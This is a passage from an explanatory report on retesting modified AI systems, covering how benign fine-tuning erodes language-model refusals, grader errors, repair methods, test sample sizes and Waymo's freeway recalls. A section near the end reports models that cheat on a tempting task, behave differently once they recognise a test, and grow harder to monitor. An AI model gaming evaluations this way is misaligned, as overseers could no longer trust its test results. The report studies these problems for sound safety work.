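| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA score | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% |

Both models refused less often after each of these changes, but usually only slightly. In the worst case, Gemma failed to refuse about 24 of 200 requests after healthcare training, up from 3. Llama became more truthful after training on law and finance but refused a little less, so a developer can't infer one result from the other.

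Medical fine-tuning does not consistently make models less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models as the controller of a simulated robot that helps hospital patients. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medicine, and another language model judged whether each response violated medical ethics. Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general models, and seven of these committed violations less often than their originals. On average, the medical versions' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.451).

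Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and the effect varied between model families. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its original at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion. Many models also had little safety to lose in this job, since the average violation rate across all 72 was 54.4%.

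Fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes does almost no damage to safety behaviour. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on 1,000 ordinary instructions and rated their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The models' averages on one standard test were between 1.00 and 1.13. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a safety score for Qwen3-8B, on which higher is safer, dropped from about 5 to below 1 during training on 5,000 examples from Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions. The two experiments used different models, data, scoring and amounts of training, so it is unclear what explains the gap.

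Image generators can lose safety in a similar way. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven methods for suppressing nudity, violence and other unsafe content in Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning the treated models on harmless pictures. Harmfulness rose for four of the eleven methods after training on ordinary photographs, six after training with captions in other languages, and two after training on art or medical images. Image quality improved for all eleven in the researchers' before-and-after comparison, so a developer who checked only quality would have considered the update a success.

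The sizes of these scores are hard to trust, because some imply that the model's harmfulness fell by more than its starting level. LoRA preserved more safety than full fine-tuning for six methods and less for four, but the LoRA runs were shorter.

### When the grader is wrong

Researchers rarely have time to read every answer from dozens of fine-tuned models, so they use software to grade the answers. This software may register a change in wording as a change in safety. Paramkusham's program identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe. After legal training, Llama often wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe. The program missed these, so the first version of the paper reported a collapse in safety, with the model failing to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests. The correct figure was 10.2%.

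Even a correct count of refusal phrases doesn't measure harm, because an answer without one may still be useless. In one of Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, 94% of answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but the average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5.

A language-model grader can judge the content of an answer, but it makes other mistakes. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automated grader, Qwen3Guard, flagged 5.2% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, averaged over three training runs. The share flagged in English did not clearly change.

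Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one run without knowing which version of the model had written them. By the grader's count, the rise in that run was 14.1 points. The readers found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, or about 40% to 75% of the grader's figure. One member of the team also read samples of the answers and found no statistically clear rise.

A grader's mistakes cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if the grader makes them at the same rate both times. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after fine-tuning, and the grader catches 80% of those. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers before and 7% after, because the fine-tuned model writes in a different style, the flagged share rises from 5.9% to 10.7% with no change in actual harm. Something like this seems to have happened here. Among answers the author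 judged safe in one sample, the grader flagged 3 of 148 from the original model and 9 of 135 from the fine-tuned one.

A developer can look for this problem by running the same grader on answers to harmless requests. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that the share of these answers it flagged in Korean rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning. Subtracting this from the average rise of 12.7 points on harmful requests leaves 7.2, which is closer to the human readings. The correction is rough because the harmless requests were written to sound dangerous and nobody read the answers to them.

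Changing the grader would not have helped much, because Qwen3Guard matched human labels on 24 of 30 Korean answers, while three alternatives matched them on 18, 20 and 22. People also disagree with each other. In a repeat of the experiment with IBM's Granite model, the grader's Korean figure rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but only two of the four human readers confirmed a rise.

A developer who tests only in the training languages could miss weakened safety behaviour in other languages. Tiny Aya's Korean figure, for example, rose just as much when the training data contained no Korean. A general safety test can also miss problems in the model's new field. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested a medical version of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. It complied with none of 100 general harmful requests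 but with 28.8% of harmful medical ones.

### Why refusals weaken

One explanation is that fine-tuning reduces activity along an internal direction connected to refusal, which should make the model refuse less. Researchers estimate this direction like a steering vector, by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Chhabra and colleagues compared the medical Llama-2 with the original model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The medical model represented the two kinds of request more similarly, and the layer they examined contributed about a quarter less activity along the refusal direction. Almost none of that loss came from the layer's own weights, so it must have been receiving a weaker signal from earlier layers.

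*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion weights, reports that harmfulness stays readable in a model's activity while refusals decline. This is compatible with Chhabra's result, because a signal can weaken and still be readable. For example, if two equally large groups of requests lie four standard deviations apart, a simple cut-off sorts about 98% of them correctly. If the signal weakens by a quarter, to three standard deviations, a cut-off still sorts about 93% correctly.

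The kind of change to the weights matters more than its size. When Nikkumbh and colleagues changed Tiny Aya's weights at random by as much as fine-tuning had, the share of flagged Korean answers moved by only 0.3 points, compared with 14.1 for the real update. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's weights during training and found that they drifted steadily in the direction that training on harmful answers would move them. The weights barely moved along the direction of safety training, so fine-tuning did not simply reverse safety training. Most of the drift came early, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score dropped steeply later, as if the model could withstand a certain amount of drift.

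Drift in a harmful direction doesn't always reduce safety, though. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the weight changes from ordinary data with those from two harmful datasets and found similarities of 0.11 and 0.29, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. A model trained on this kind of ordinary data still had a harm score of 1.00, meaning it clearly refused every time.

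Another explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general. Models sometimes refuse harmless questions because they sound dangerous, such as how much of a painkiller would harm a toddler. If the training data include proper answers to such questions, the model learns to answer where it would have refused, and this may spread to requests it ought to refuse. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues trained models on harmless questions and answers that the original models often refused. A content filter flagged none of the data. Average harm scores rose to between 2.08 and 2.82, compared with 4.59 to 4.74 after training on openly harmful answers. In a further experiment with four matched datasets, the original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions. The harm score after training increased with the refusal rate, from 1.07 to 2.03.

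The researchers designed these datasets to produce the effect, so the results show that it can happen, not that it usually does. The effect also can't explain all accidental damage. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 100 harmless examples that earlier researchers had singled out as risky. Its harm score was 1.59, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary data, even though the original model had refused only 2% of the 100 examples. Tiny Aya's results fit the explanation better. It refused 9.3 points fewer harmful requests in Swahili, a language that was not in its training data.

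Safety training may also mainly affect the first words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues argued in later work. Each word a model writes depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I can't help with that" nearly always continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to help. Most harmless training examples open by helping, so fine-tuning on them can make helpful openings more likely. If a model opens with a refusal for 99% of harmful requests and fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a helpful opening by ten, the share it helps with rises from 1% to about 9%.

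Chhabra's work gives some indirect support for this. Adding activity along the original model's refusal direction at the end of the prompt, just before the model chooses its first word, affected harmful requests much more than harmless ones. Adding it a few tokens earlier did not produce this difference. However, the opening of the response can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kazdan and colleagues in which fine-tuning got past defences that protect only the first words. The change also can't be limited to particular words, because Tiny Aya lost as much safety in Korean after training on English and Chinese alone.

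All three explanations could be partly right. A weaker refusal signal at the end of the prompt would make a helpful opening more likely. The signal could weaken, for example, as the model learns to answer questions it once refused.

### Emergent misalignment

In the cases so far, fine-tuning on harmless data made the model more willing to grant harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, fine-tuning on bad examples leads the model to give harmful answers even to innocent questions. A customer who says she is bored might get dangerous suggestions. A test made up only of harmful requests could miss this, and Betley and colleagues found that their models behaved differently from models that simply accept more harmful requests.

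The best-supported explanation is that the examples teach the model to act like a certain kind of character. In the experiments on removing unwanted cues, most or all of the misalignment disappeared when researchers presented the same insecure code as legitimate. Since the code was insecure either way, the difference probably came from what it implied about its author. Training for too long is at most part of the explanation, because stopping early did not help with bad medical advice.

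The pharmacy could accidentally cause emergent misalignment if it trained its assistant on an archive of careless or outdated advice. Every example in the insecure-code experiments was bad, so it is unclear how much a few mistakes in an otherwise good archive would matter. Persona vectors are one way to check the data for unwanted traits before training.

### What it costs to preserve or restore safety

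The easiest precaution is to put the training questions to the original model and read the ones it refuses. A content filter can't replace this check, since one flagged none of the data that Wang, Hu and colleagues used. The pharmacy may not be able to delete the refused questions, because customers need to know what dose is dangerous for a child. But it could add examples of similar-sounding requests that the assistant should still refuse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a more technical check, which scores each example by whether training on it would move the weights more towards a harmful model than towards a safe one.

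During training, a developer can mix in examples of refusals or restrict how the weights change. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared the two approaches using 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals. They added either one or five copies of each refusal to the training data, or they used SafeGrad, which removes the part of each training step that would make those refusals less likely. The table shows averages over two training runs.

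| | Korean answers to harmful requests that the grader flagged | Harmless English requests refused | Task score, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.2% | 9.6% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.9 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 5.9 |
| Refusals mixed in, one copy | 8.4% | 14.8% | 5.9 |
| Refusals mixed in, five copies | 6.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |

Mixing in five copies of the refusal examples almost restored the original Korean figure, but the model then refused about one in seven harmless requests that sounded dangerous. SafeGrad gave less protection but caused fewer needless refusals. The refusal examples came from the same collection of requests as the test, which may make both methods look better than they are. The grader may also favour answers with the explicit refusal phrases that the model learns from mixing, and nobody read these answers to check.

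The added examples have to be actual refusals. Gemma became much less safe when Paramkusham mixed in preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic built for safety training. After training on the same amount of medical data, the share of harmful requests Gemma failed to refuse was 45 percentage points higher with these answers than without them. Three runs on finance data that differed only in their random starting point produced failure rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. Most of the preferred answers are helpful replies, so they probably taught the model to comply. Training on them alone raised Gemma's failure rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. Paramkusham also trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but this changed almost nothing because the models barely learned to tell the two apart.

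A stricter way to limit change is to penalise it inside the model. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, train small modules that edit the model's activity and add a penalty to the usual training error:

total error = task error + λ × ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is the activity before the edit and h′ is the activity after it. P keeps only the part of the change that lies along directions connected to refusal, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that part. If the refusal direction is the first of two dimensions and an edit changes the activity by (3, 4), the penalty is 9λ, and the change of 4 adds nothing to it.

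As a stress test, Asif and Amiri trained two models on ten harmful examples. The models complied with 68% to 75% of harmful requests on three tests after ordinary LoRA, but only 1% to 3% with RefusalGuard. However, accuracy on school mathematics problems was lower with RefusalGuard, at 60.4% instead of 70.5% for Gemma-2 9B and 67.0% instead of 76.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. They consider the loss modest relative to the gain in safety, but a drop of 9 or 10 points could defeat the purpose of fine-tuning. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Paramkusham cites work by Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that a model's safety and its general abilities cannot be cleanly separated in its weights.

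A model that has already lost safety can sometimes be repaired without more training. Chhabra and colleagues' method, SPECTRA, changes one layer's weights so that its output h becomes:

h′ = h + α(r·Πh)r

In this formula, r is the original model's refusal direction, α sets the strength, and Π keeps the part of the activity h that is strongest on harmful requests. With α = 0.5, the formula pushes a harmful request with r·Πh = 4 towards refusal by 2, and a harmless request with r·Πh = 0.2 by only 0.1. Ordinary steering would push both requests by the same amount.

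The benefit varied between models. For a finance version of Gemma-2 9B, compliance with harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, while for a finance version of Llama-2 it fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%. The Gemma model's score on a reading test also dropped from 91% to 86%. Chhabra and colleagues had to tune the strength of the repair separately for each model. Needless refusals rose by an average of only 0.2 points across five models, compared with 15.0 for SafeMERGE, a rival repair method. However, Chhabra and colleagues measured this on everyday instructions, which seldom sound dangerous. The harmless requests in Nikkumbh's test would be a harder check.

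Paramkusham tried another repair, training a separate LoRA adapter on the HH-RLHF answers and adding half of its weight changes to the fine-tuned model. This left refusals roughly unchanged but lowered Gemma's truthfulness score by about 4 more points. In an earlier version of the experiment, a mistake in how the software combined the two sets of changes lowered the models' refusal rate on harmful requests by 9 points. Repairs therefore need the same safety tests as the original fine-tuning.

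Adding a reminder to the prompt is easier than any of these methods, but it made the robot controllers only slightly safer. When Nakao and Takemoto instructed the 17 least safe models to be responsible and avoid harmful content, the average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also raised the small MedGemma model's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%, which would make it useless as a health attendant.

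## Testing the modified system before release

Before testing a modified system, a team has to write down what the system must do, what it must avoid, and which results count as passing. It needs to include what the system must do because a model that refuses nearly every request would pass a test that counted only harmful answers. A team that sets pass marks after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones the system has already met.

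For the hospital that wants to run its deterioration alert on general wards, the programme might look like this. The criteria are only examples.

| Step | What it can reveal | Criterion fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Run the alert on stored ward records | Lost accuracy in the new setting | Sensitivity of about 80%, measured to within 5 points; at most 11 alarms per 100 patients |
| Split the results by subgroup | Weak performance that the average hides | Sensitivity of at least 70% in patients over 80 and in patients recovering from surgery |
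| Stress tests | Dependence on conditions that may change | No large change in the score when one temperature reading is missing |
| Repeat the old tests | Damage caused by the modification | No clear rise in errors on the intensive-care cases, if one version will serve both units |
| Silent trial | Faulty data feeds and late scores | 99% of scores arrive within five minutes of a new measurement |
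| Staged release | How staff respond | Nurses answer 90% of alarms within 15 minutes |

The National Academies describe scenario-driven development as a way to set such criteria. Engineers divide the operational domain into a catalogue of situations and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. A separate team writes the test requirements and collects its own test data. If several teams draw up requirements independently and largely agree, that is a good sign that they are sound.

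The pharmacy chain's catalogue might include a pregnant customer, a parcel with two medicines that interact, and a question about a child's dose. No catalogue for a public service will be complete, because customers will always ask something that nobody listed.

### How many cases a test needs

Calculating a sample size takes little arithmetic. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bennett, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI for heart ultrasound, notes that many AI studies in healthcare don't justify their sample size, although reporting guidelines ask them to.

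If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is at least 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 cases is at most 4.9%. A team that sees no failures in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of cases.

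To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, the number of positive cases needed is:

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) ÷ d²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, this gives 246 patients who deteriorate. If 1% of patients on a ward deteriorate, the hospital needs the records of about 24,600 patients to find that many.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed |
|---|---|
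| Failure rate below 1%, with no failures | 300 |
| Failure rate below 1%, with up to two failures | 630 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, with no failures | 3,000 |
| Sensitivity of 80%, to within 10 points | 62 positive cases, or 6,200 patients at 1% prevalence |
| Sensitivity of 80%, to within 5 points | 246 positive cases, or 24,600 patients at 1% prevalence |

These are minimums, and a good system can easily fail a test that small. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300 cases. If the team plans for 630 cases and allows two failures, the same assistant passes 97% of the time. Similarly, if the hospital requires the bottom of the estimated range for sensitivity to be at least 75%, an alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass only about half the time with 246 positive cases. It would need roughly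 550 positive cases to pass four times out of five.

The test cases also have to be independent. If 300 test questions are 30 questions worded ten ways each, and the assistant treats every wording alike, the team has only about 30 cases, and a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%. If the team fixes the failures it found, it needs new cases to test the fix, because it fitted the fix to the old ones.

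### When the numbers are out of reach

The hospital may not have to wait for 24,600 new patients. Deaths and transfers to intensive care are already in its records, so if it admits 2,000 ward patients a month, it can run the alert on about a year of stored data. This works only if the records show what staff had entered at each moment. Otherwise, if staff entered a blood test six hours late, the alert would be tested with information it could not have had at the time.

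Some outcomes take a lot of work to establish, for instance when two doctors have to read each set of notes. The hospital can then sample by outcome, with 246 patients who deteriorated and a few hundred who did not. It can measure sensitivity on the first group and specificity on the second, then combine them with the ward's real prevalence. The 246 must be a random sample of everyone who deteriorated, because a sample of the most obvious cases would make the alert look better than it is.

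Hospitals with similar wards can pool their cases if they check that results don't differ much between sites. A single hospital with 62 positive cases can still measure sensitivity to within about 10 points, but it should plan for a sensitivity of 70% rather than 80%.

Simulated or specially written cases are useful for finding failures, particularly rare and dangerous ones. They are poor evidence of how often failures occur, because whoever wrote the cases decided how common each situation would be. The National Academies also warn that performance can drop when a system moves from simulated to real data.

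If none of this yields enough evidence, the team can reduce the harm failures would cause, for example by having a pharmacist approve each reply or by excluding questions about children. It can also limit the number of uses. If the team knows only that the failure rate is below 1%, 100 supervised conversations should produce at most about one failure on average, while a million unsupervised ones could produce close to 10,000. The team should not release the system if even one failure would be intolerable and nobody could catch it in time.

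### Local data, subgroups and stress tests

Medical AI is often less accurate at a new hospital, but many developers never test for this. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on AI models that predict lung and breathing problems around the time of surgery. Only nine reported a test at another institution. Two studies tested a model on later patients at the hospitals that had supplied its training data, and performance dropped substantially even there. Bennett and colleagues describe growing calls to test medical AI at each site before it is used there and to keep checking it afterwards.

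Important subgroups can be defined by traits other than age, sex or race. In one ultrasound study that Bennett and colleagues describe, a model that estimated how well the heart pumps made larger errors when the image was poor or when part of the heart wall moved abnormally. Reviewing a system's worst errors is a good way to find such groups, but the team then needs new cases to confirm that the weakness is real.

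Measuring performance in subgroups takes much more data. If one group accounts for a tenth of the patients who deteriorate, measuring the system's sensitivity in that group to within 5 points takes 2,460 deteriorating patients overall, or 246,000 ward patients. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to perform poorly by chance. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on who could be harmed, and collect more cases from them.

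In a stress test, engineers change the inputs on purpose. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. They suggest replacing image backgrounds or randomly changing inputs that should not matter, then checking whether the answer changes. The hospital could remove a temperature reading, delay a blood pressure or move the time of a blood test from 3 a.m. to noon. It should also make changes that ought to raise the score, because an alert that ignored every input would pass a test that only checked whether the score stayed the same.

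If people may attack the system, testers also have to search for inputs that cause errors, both by hand and with software that generates attacks. If they find none, that result covers only the attacks they tried. The Academies point out a similar limit on tests with unfamiliar objects. The results are valid only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter later, and nobody can check that before release.

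### Why equal scores don't show equal safety

A retrained hospital alert may score exactly as well as the old version on the old test and still behave very differently on the ward. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of many equally good models training will produce.

The earlier example of a model with the output p × a + q × b shows how this can happen. Here a, the correct output, measures disease, and b now marks the type of scanner instead of the hospital. The two are always equal in the training data, so every model with p + q = 1 is perfect on the old test. Training raises p and q by equal amounts, so their final values depend on their starting values.

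| | Start | End | Old test | Output for a diseased patient on a new scanner, where b is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | p = 0.6, q = 0 | p = 0.8, q = 0.2 | Perfect | 0.8 |
| Model B | p = 0, q = 0.6 | p = 0.2, q = 0.8 | Perfect | 0.2 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, Model A catches every such patient and Model B misses them all. The developer used the same data and procedure for both.

D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in real systems when they trained groups of models that differed only in their random starting point. The models scored alike on the ordinary test, but their scores diverged on stress tests, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Language models can vary in the same way. Paramkusham's three training runs on finance data had different random starting points and produced models with very different refusal rates.

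A team should test the exact version it will release, even if an earlier version made by the same procedure passed. If it has the budget, it should train several versions and run the stress tests on all of them. If their results differ widely, passing the old test is not enough to predict the behaviour being tested. The team can then choose the version that does best, but it has to confirm that choice on new cases, because the best of several results is partly due to luck.

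### Repeating the old tests

The team should repeat the old tests on the same cases and compare the answers one by one. This detects much smaller changes than comparing two averages. Suppose that, out of 1,000 old cases, the modified system gets 30 wrong that it used to get right, and 10 right that it used to get wrong. Accuracy has fallen by only 2 percentage points. But if the modification had no overall effect, the 40 changed answers would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in 1,000 tries. If the team had instead tested the two versions on separate sets of 1,000 cases and they had scored 90% and 88%, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

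The team should also read the 30 new errors, since 30 minor slips are less serious than three missed emergencies. The repeated tests should cover any behavior the modification could have accidentally damaged, such as refusals after fine-tuning. Any real incident that led to an earlier fix should stay in the test set permanently.

### Running silently, then releasing in stages

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but its outputs don't affect any decision. The old version of Epic's sepsis model ran silently alongside the new one. In a silent trial of the hospital's alert, the software would receive each ward patient's measurements as nurses enter them and store its scores where ward staff cannot see them.

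Running the modified system on live data with its alarms hidden from staff reveals problems that tests on stored records can miss, such as a data feed that stops at midnight or a score that arrives after the patient has gone to intensive care. It also measures accuracy more fairly than a trial in which staff see the alarms, because nobody prevents a predicted event by acting on the prediction. The hospital has to decide beforehand what to do if someone analysing the results notices an urgent alarm for a patient who is still on the ward.

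How long the trial should last depends on what it measures. With 2,000 ward patients a month, one month is enough to check, to within about 1.4 percentage points, whether 10.7% of patients trigger the alert. But only about 20 of the 2,000 deteriorate each month, so measuring sensitivity to within 5 points would take a year. A reasonable plan is to estimate sensitivity from stored records and use a shorter silent trial to check the live data and the number of alerts.

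A silent trial cannot show how nurses respond to alarms, so the hospital has to release the alert to find out. It should start with one ward, where a specialist nurse reviews every alarm. It can add more wards once the first has met its criteria.

The hospital should set the conditions for stopping each stage before it begins. For the worst events, such as a death after the software failed to send an alarm, a single case should be enough. For less serious failures, stopping at the first case would end most releases for no good reason. Suppose the hospital expects one such failure per 1,000 patients and a stage covers 1,000 patients. If it pauses at four failures, it will pause only 2% of the time when the expected rate is right, and 73% of the time when the true rate is five per 1,000. A named person must have the authority to stop the release, and the previous arrangement must still work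 so that the ward can go back to it.

### Testing a language-model assistant

The pharmacy chain could begin by testing the assistant on a list of medical questions with known correct answers. But customers will have whole conversations with the assistant, and it can give several good replies and then a dangerous one. If 1% of replies are wrong and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one wrong reply.

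In a more realistic test, an actor or another language model plays a customer who reveals certain facts only if asked, for example that a feverish child weighs 9 kilograms and has already had one dose. The assistant passes if it finds out both facts before recommending a dose. Each conversation counts as one trial, so 300 conversations without a failure support the 1% limit, but 300 replies from 30 conversations do not.

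The same conversation can also turn out differently each time, because these models generate text partly at random. If the assistant goes wrong in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and five runs still have a 33% chance.

The chain should test the assistant with its final system prompt, tools, filters and human reviewers in place. When Anthropic disputed the test of chatbots' election answers, part of the dispute was whether Claude's usual safeguards had been active. Testing the complete product avoids that dispute. To do this, the chain would connect the assistant to a copy of the pharmacy's prescription records and check what happens when the database is slow, empty or wrong.

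Testing the model with its filter switched off is also worthwhile. If 2% of the model's answers are harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, 0.2% of all answers are harmful and reach customers. If an update cuts the filter's catch rate to 50%, that share rises fivefold to 1%, even though the model is the same. The team can't calculate this share by multiplying error rates measured on different test sets, because the requests that mislead the model may also be more likely to get past the filter.

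A silent trial is harder to arrange for an assistant than for an alert. The chain can have the assistant draft a reply to a real customer without sending it. But the customer will respond to what the human employee wrote, so the trial fairly tests only first replies. Testing longer conversations requires a simulated customer or a staged release in which a pharmacist approves every message.

### When a model recognises the test

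A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), OpenAI researchers compared how agents behave in safety tests and in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models behaved safely less often in the tests than in comparable real situations.

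An agent's test results seem to depend on the purpose it attributes to the test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found a change in the more worrying direction. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It is consistent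 with OpenAI's result, though, because the added line revealed both that this was a test and what it measured.

Developers can look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. The post objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. This objection is fair, because readers can't tell from the 43% alone whether the model is safer or less safe than it appeared.

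Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to check a modified system, but it may be getting less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

The pharmacy chain can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations, with customers' personal details removed, and by avoiding neat puzzles that make a conversation look artificial. After a limited release, it can compare the assistant's behaviour in matched test and real conversations, as OpenAI has begun to do. Without that comparison, the chain won't know whether its test results are too favourable or too harsh.

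### A driverless taxi service on new roads

A driverless taxi company extends a tested system to a new use when it opens in another city, adds freeways to its routes or begins to drive in heavy rain. Its engineers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the car to drive itself, including the area, types of road, speeds, hours and weather. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), EU rules from 2022 tie a system's acceptance criteria to this domain, so passing on city streets does not qualify a system for freeways.

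The car also has to detect when it is leaving the domain. The National Academies describe a detector that uses satellite positioning to locate the car and cameras to measure the light and check for fog or rain. If the detector relies on machine learning, it will make mistakes too. Construction is harder to detect because closing a freeway lane doesn't change its location on the map, so the car has to recognise the cones.

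*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists simulation, closed courses and public roads as the three basic types of testing used by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. By then the company had driven over 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a trained operator in the driver's seat. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company commits to moving into new environments and operating conditions only when its methods support a finding that the system is ready. It also promises to monitor whether the cars meet the standards on which it based that approval.

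The recalls and investigations of 2025 and 2026 show several situations in which the released cars did not meet a reasonable standard.

| Situation | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six | Recall in December 2025; federal review of the fix from November 2026 |
| Freeway ramp closures and construction zones | Cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed areas in April and May 2026 | Temporary freeway restriction; recall of nearly 3,900 cars in June |
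| Closed freeway lanes | Eight incidents from October 1 to November 6, 2026, and three on November 9 | California freeway ban; end of freeway trips nationwide; recall of 4,488 cars |
| Police directing traffic by hand | Cars failed to stay stopped | Second recall of the same 4,488 cars |

The school bus case is a warning about how companies test fixes. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Waymo said it had installed new software on all affected cars by mid-November 2025, but the US road safety regulator found that most of the incidents happened after that. The fix did not stop the violations, and the regulator is now examining whether it was adequate. The fix may still have made violations less frequent, because the period after it was much longer than the period before it. The rate of violations per encounter with a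 stopped school bus would be a better measure of its effect.

Waymo had examples of the freeway problem months before the autumn incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* says the June recall followed the company's review of the incidents in April and May. Waymo could have added those incidents to the regression tests that every later version had to pass. The cars were back on freeways by October, and more of them drove into closed lanes.

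Waymo updated the software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day, another car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's motor vehicle department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then ended freeway trips across the country.

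Waymo's testing may still be good in general despite these failures. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of the autumn. If the crash figure is right, its testing has dealt well with the situations that cause most serious crashes. But encounters with cones or roadblocks are a very small part of all driving, so a car can handle them badly and still have an excellent overall record.

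A quiet period after the November update would have been weak evidence for some time. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. At that rate, the cars would need two weeks without an incident before Waymo could say with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. To show that it had fallen by 90%, they would need about 140 days, assuming they did the same amount of freeway driving. (The three incidents on November 9 count for less than three independent failures, because the cars entered the same construction zone.)

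Waymo could get the evidence sooner by testing for the rare situation. It could set up lane closures on a test track with different cones, signs and lighting, then send cars past real closures with trained operators ready to take over. If the cars passed 300 varied closures without an operator intervening, the failure rate would be below about 1% per closure. That would justify a small next stage but not the return of the whole fleet, because at a 1% failure rate, one car would still enter a closed lane for every 100 closures the fleet met.

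## Legal rules on changing an approved AI system

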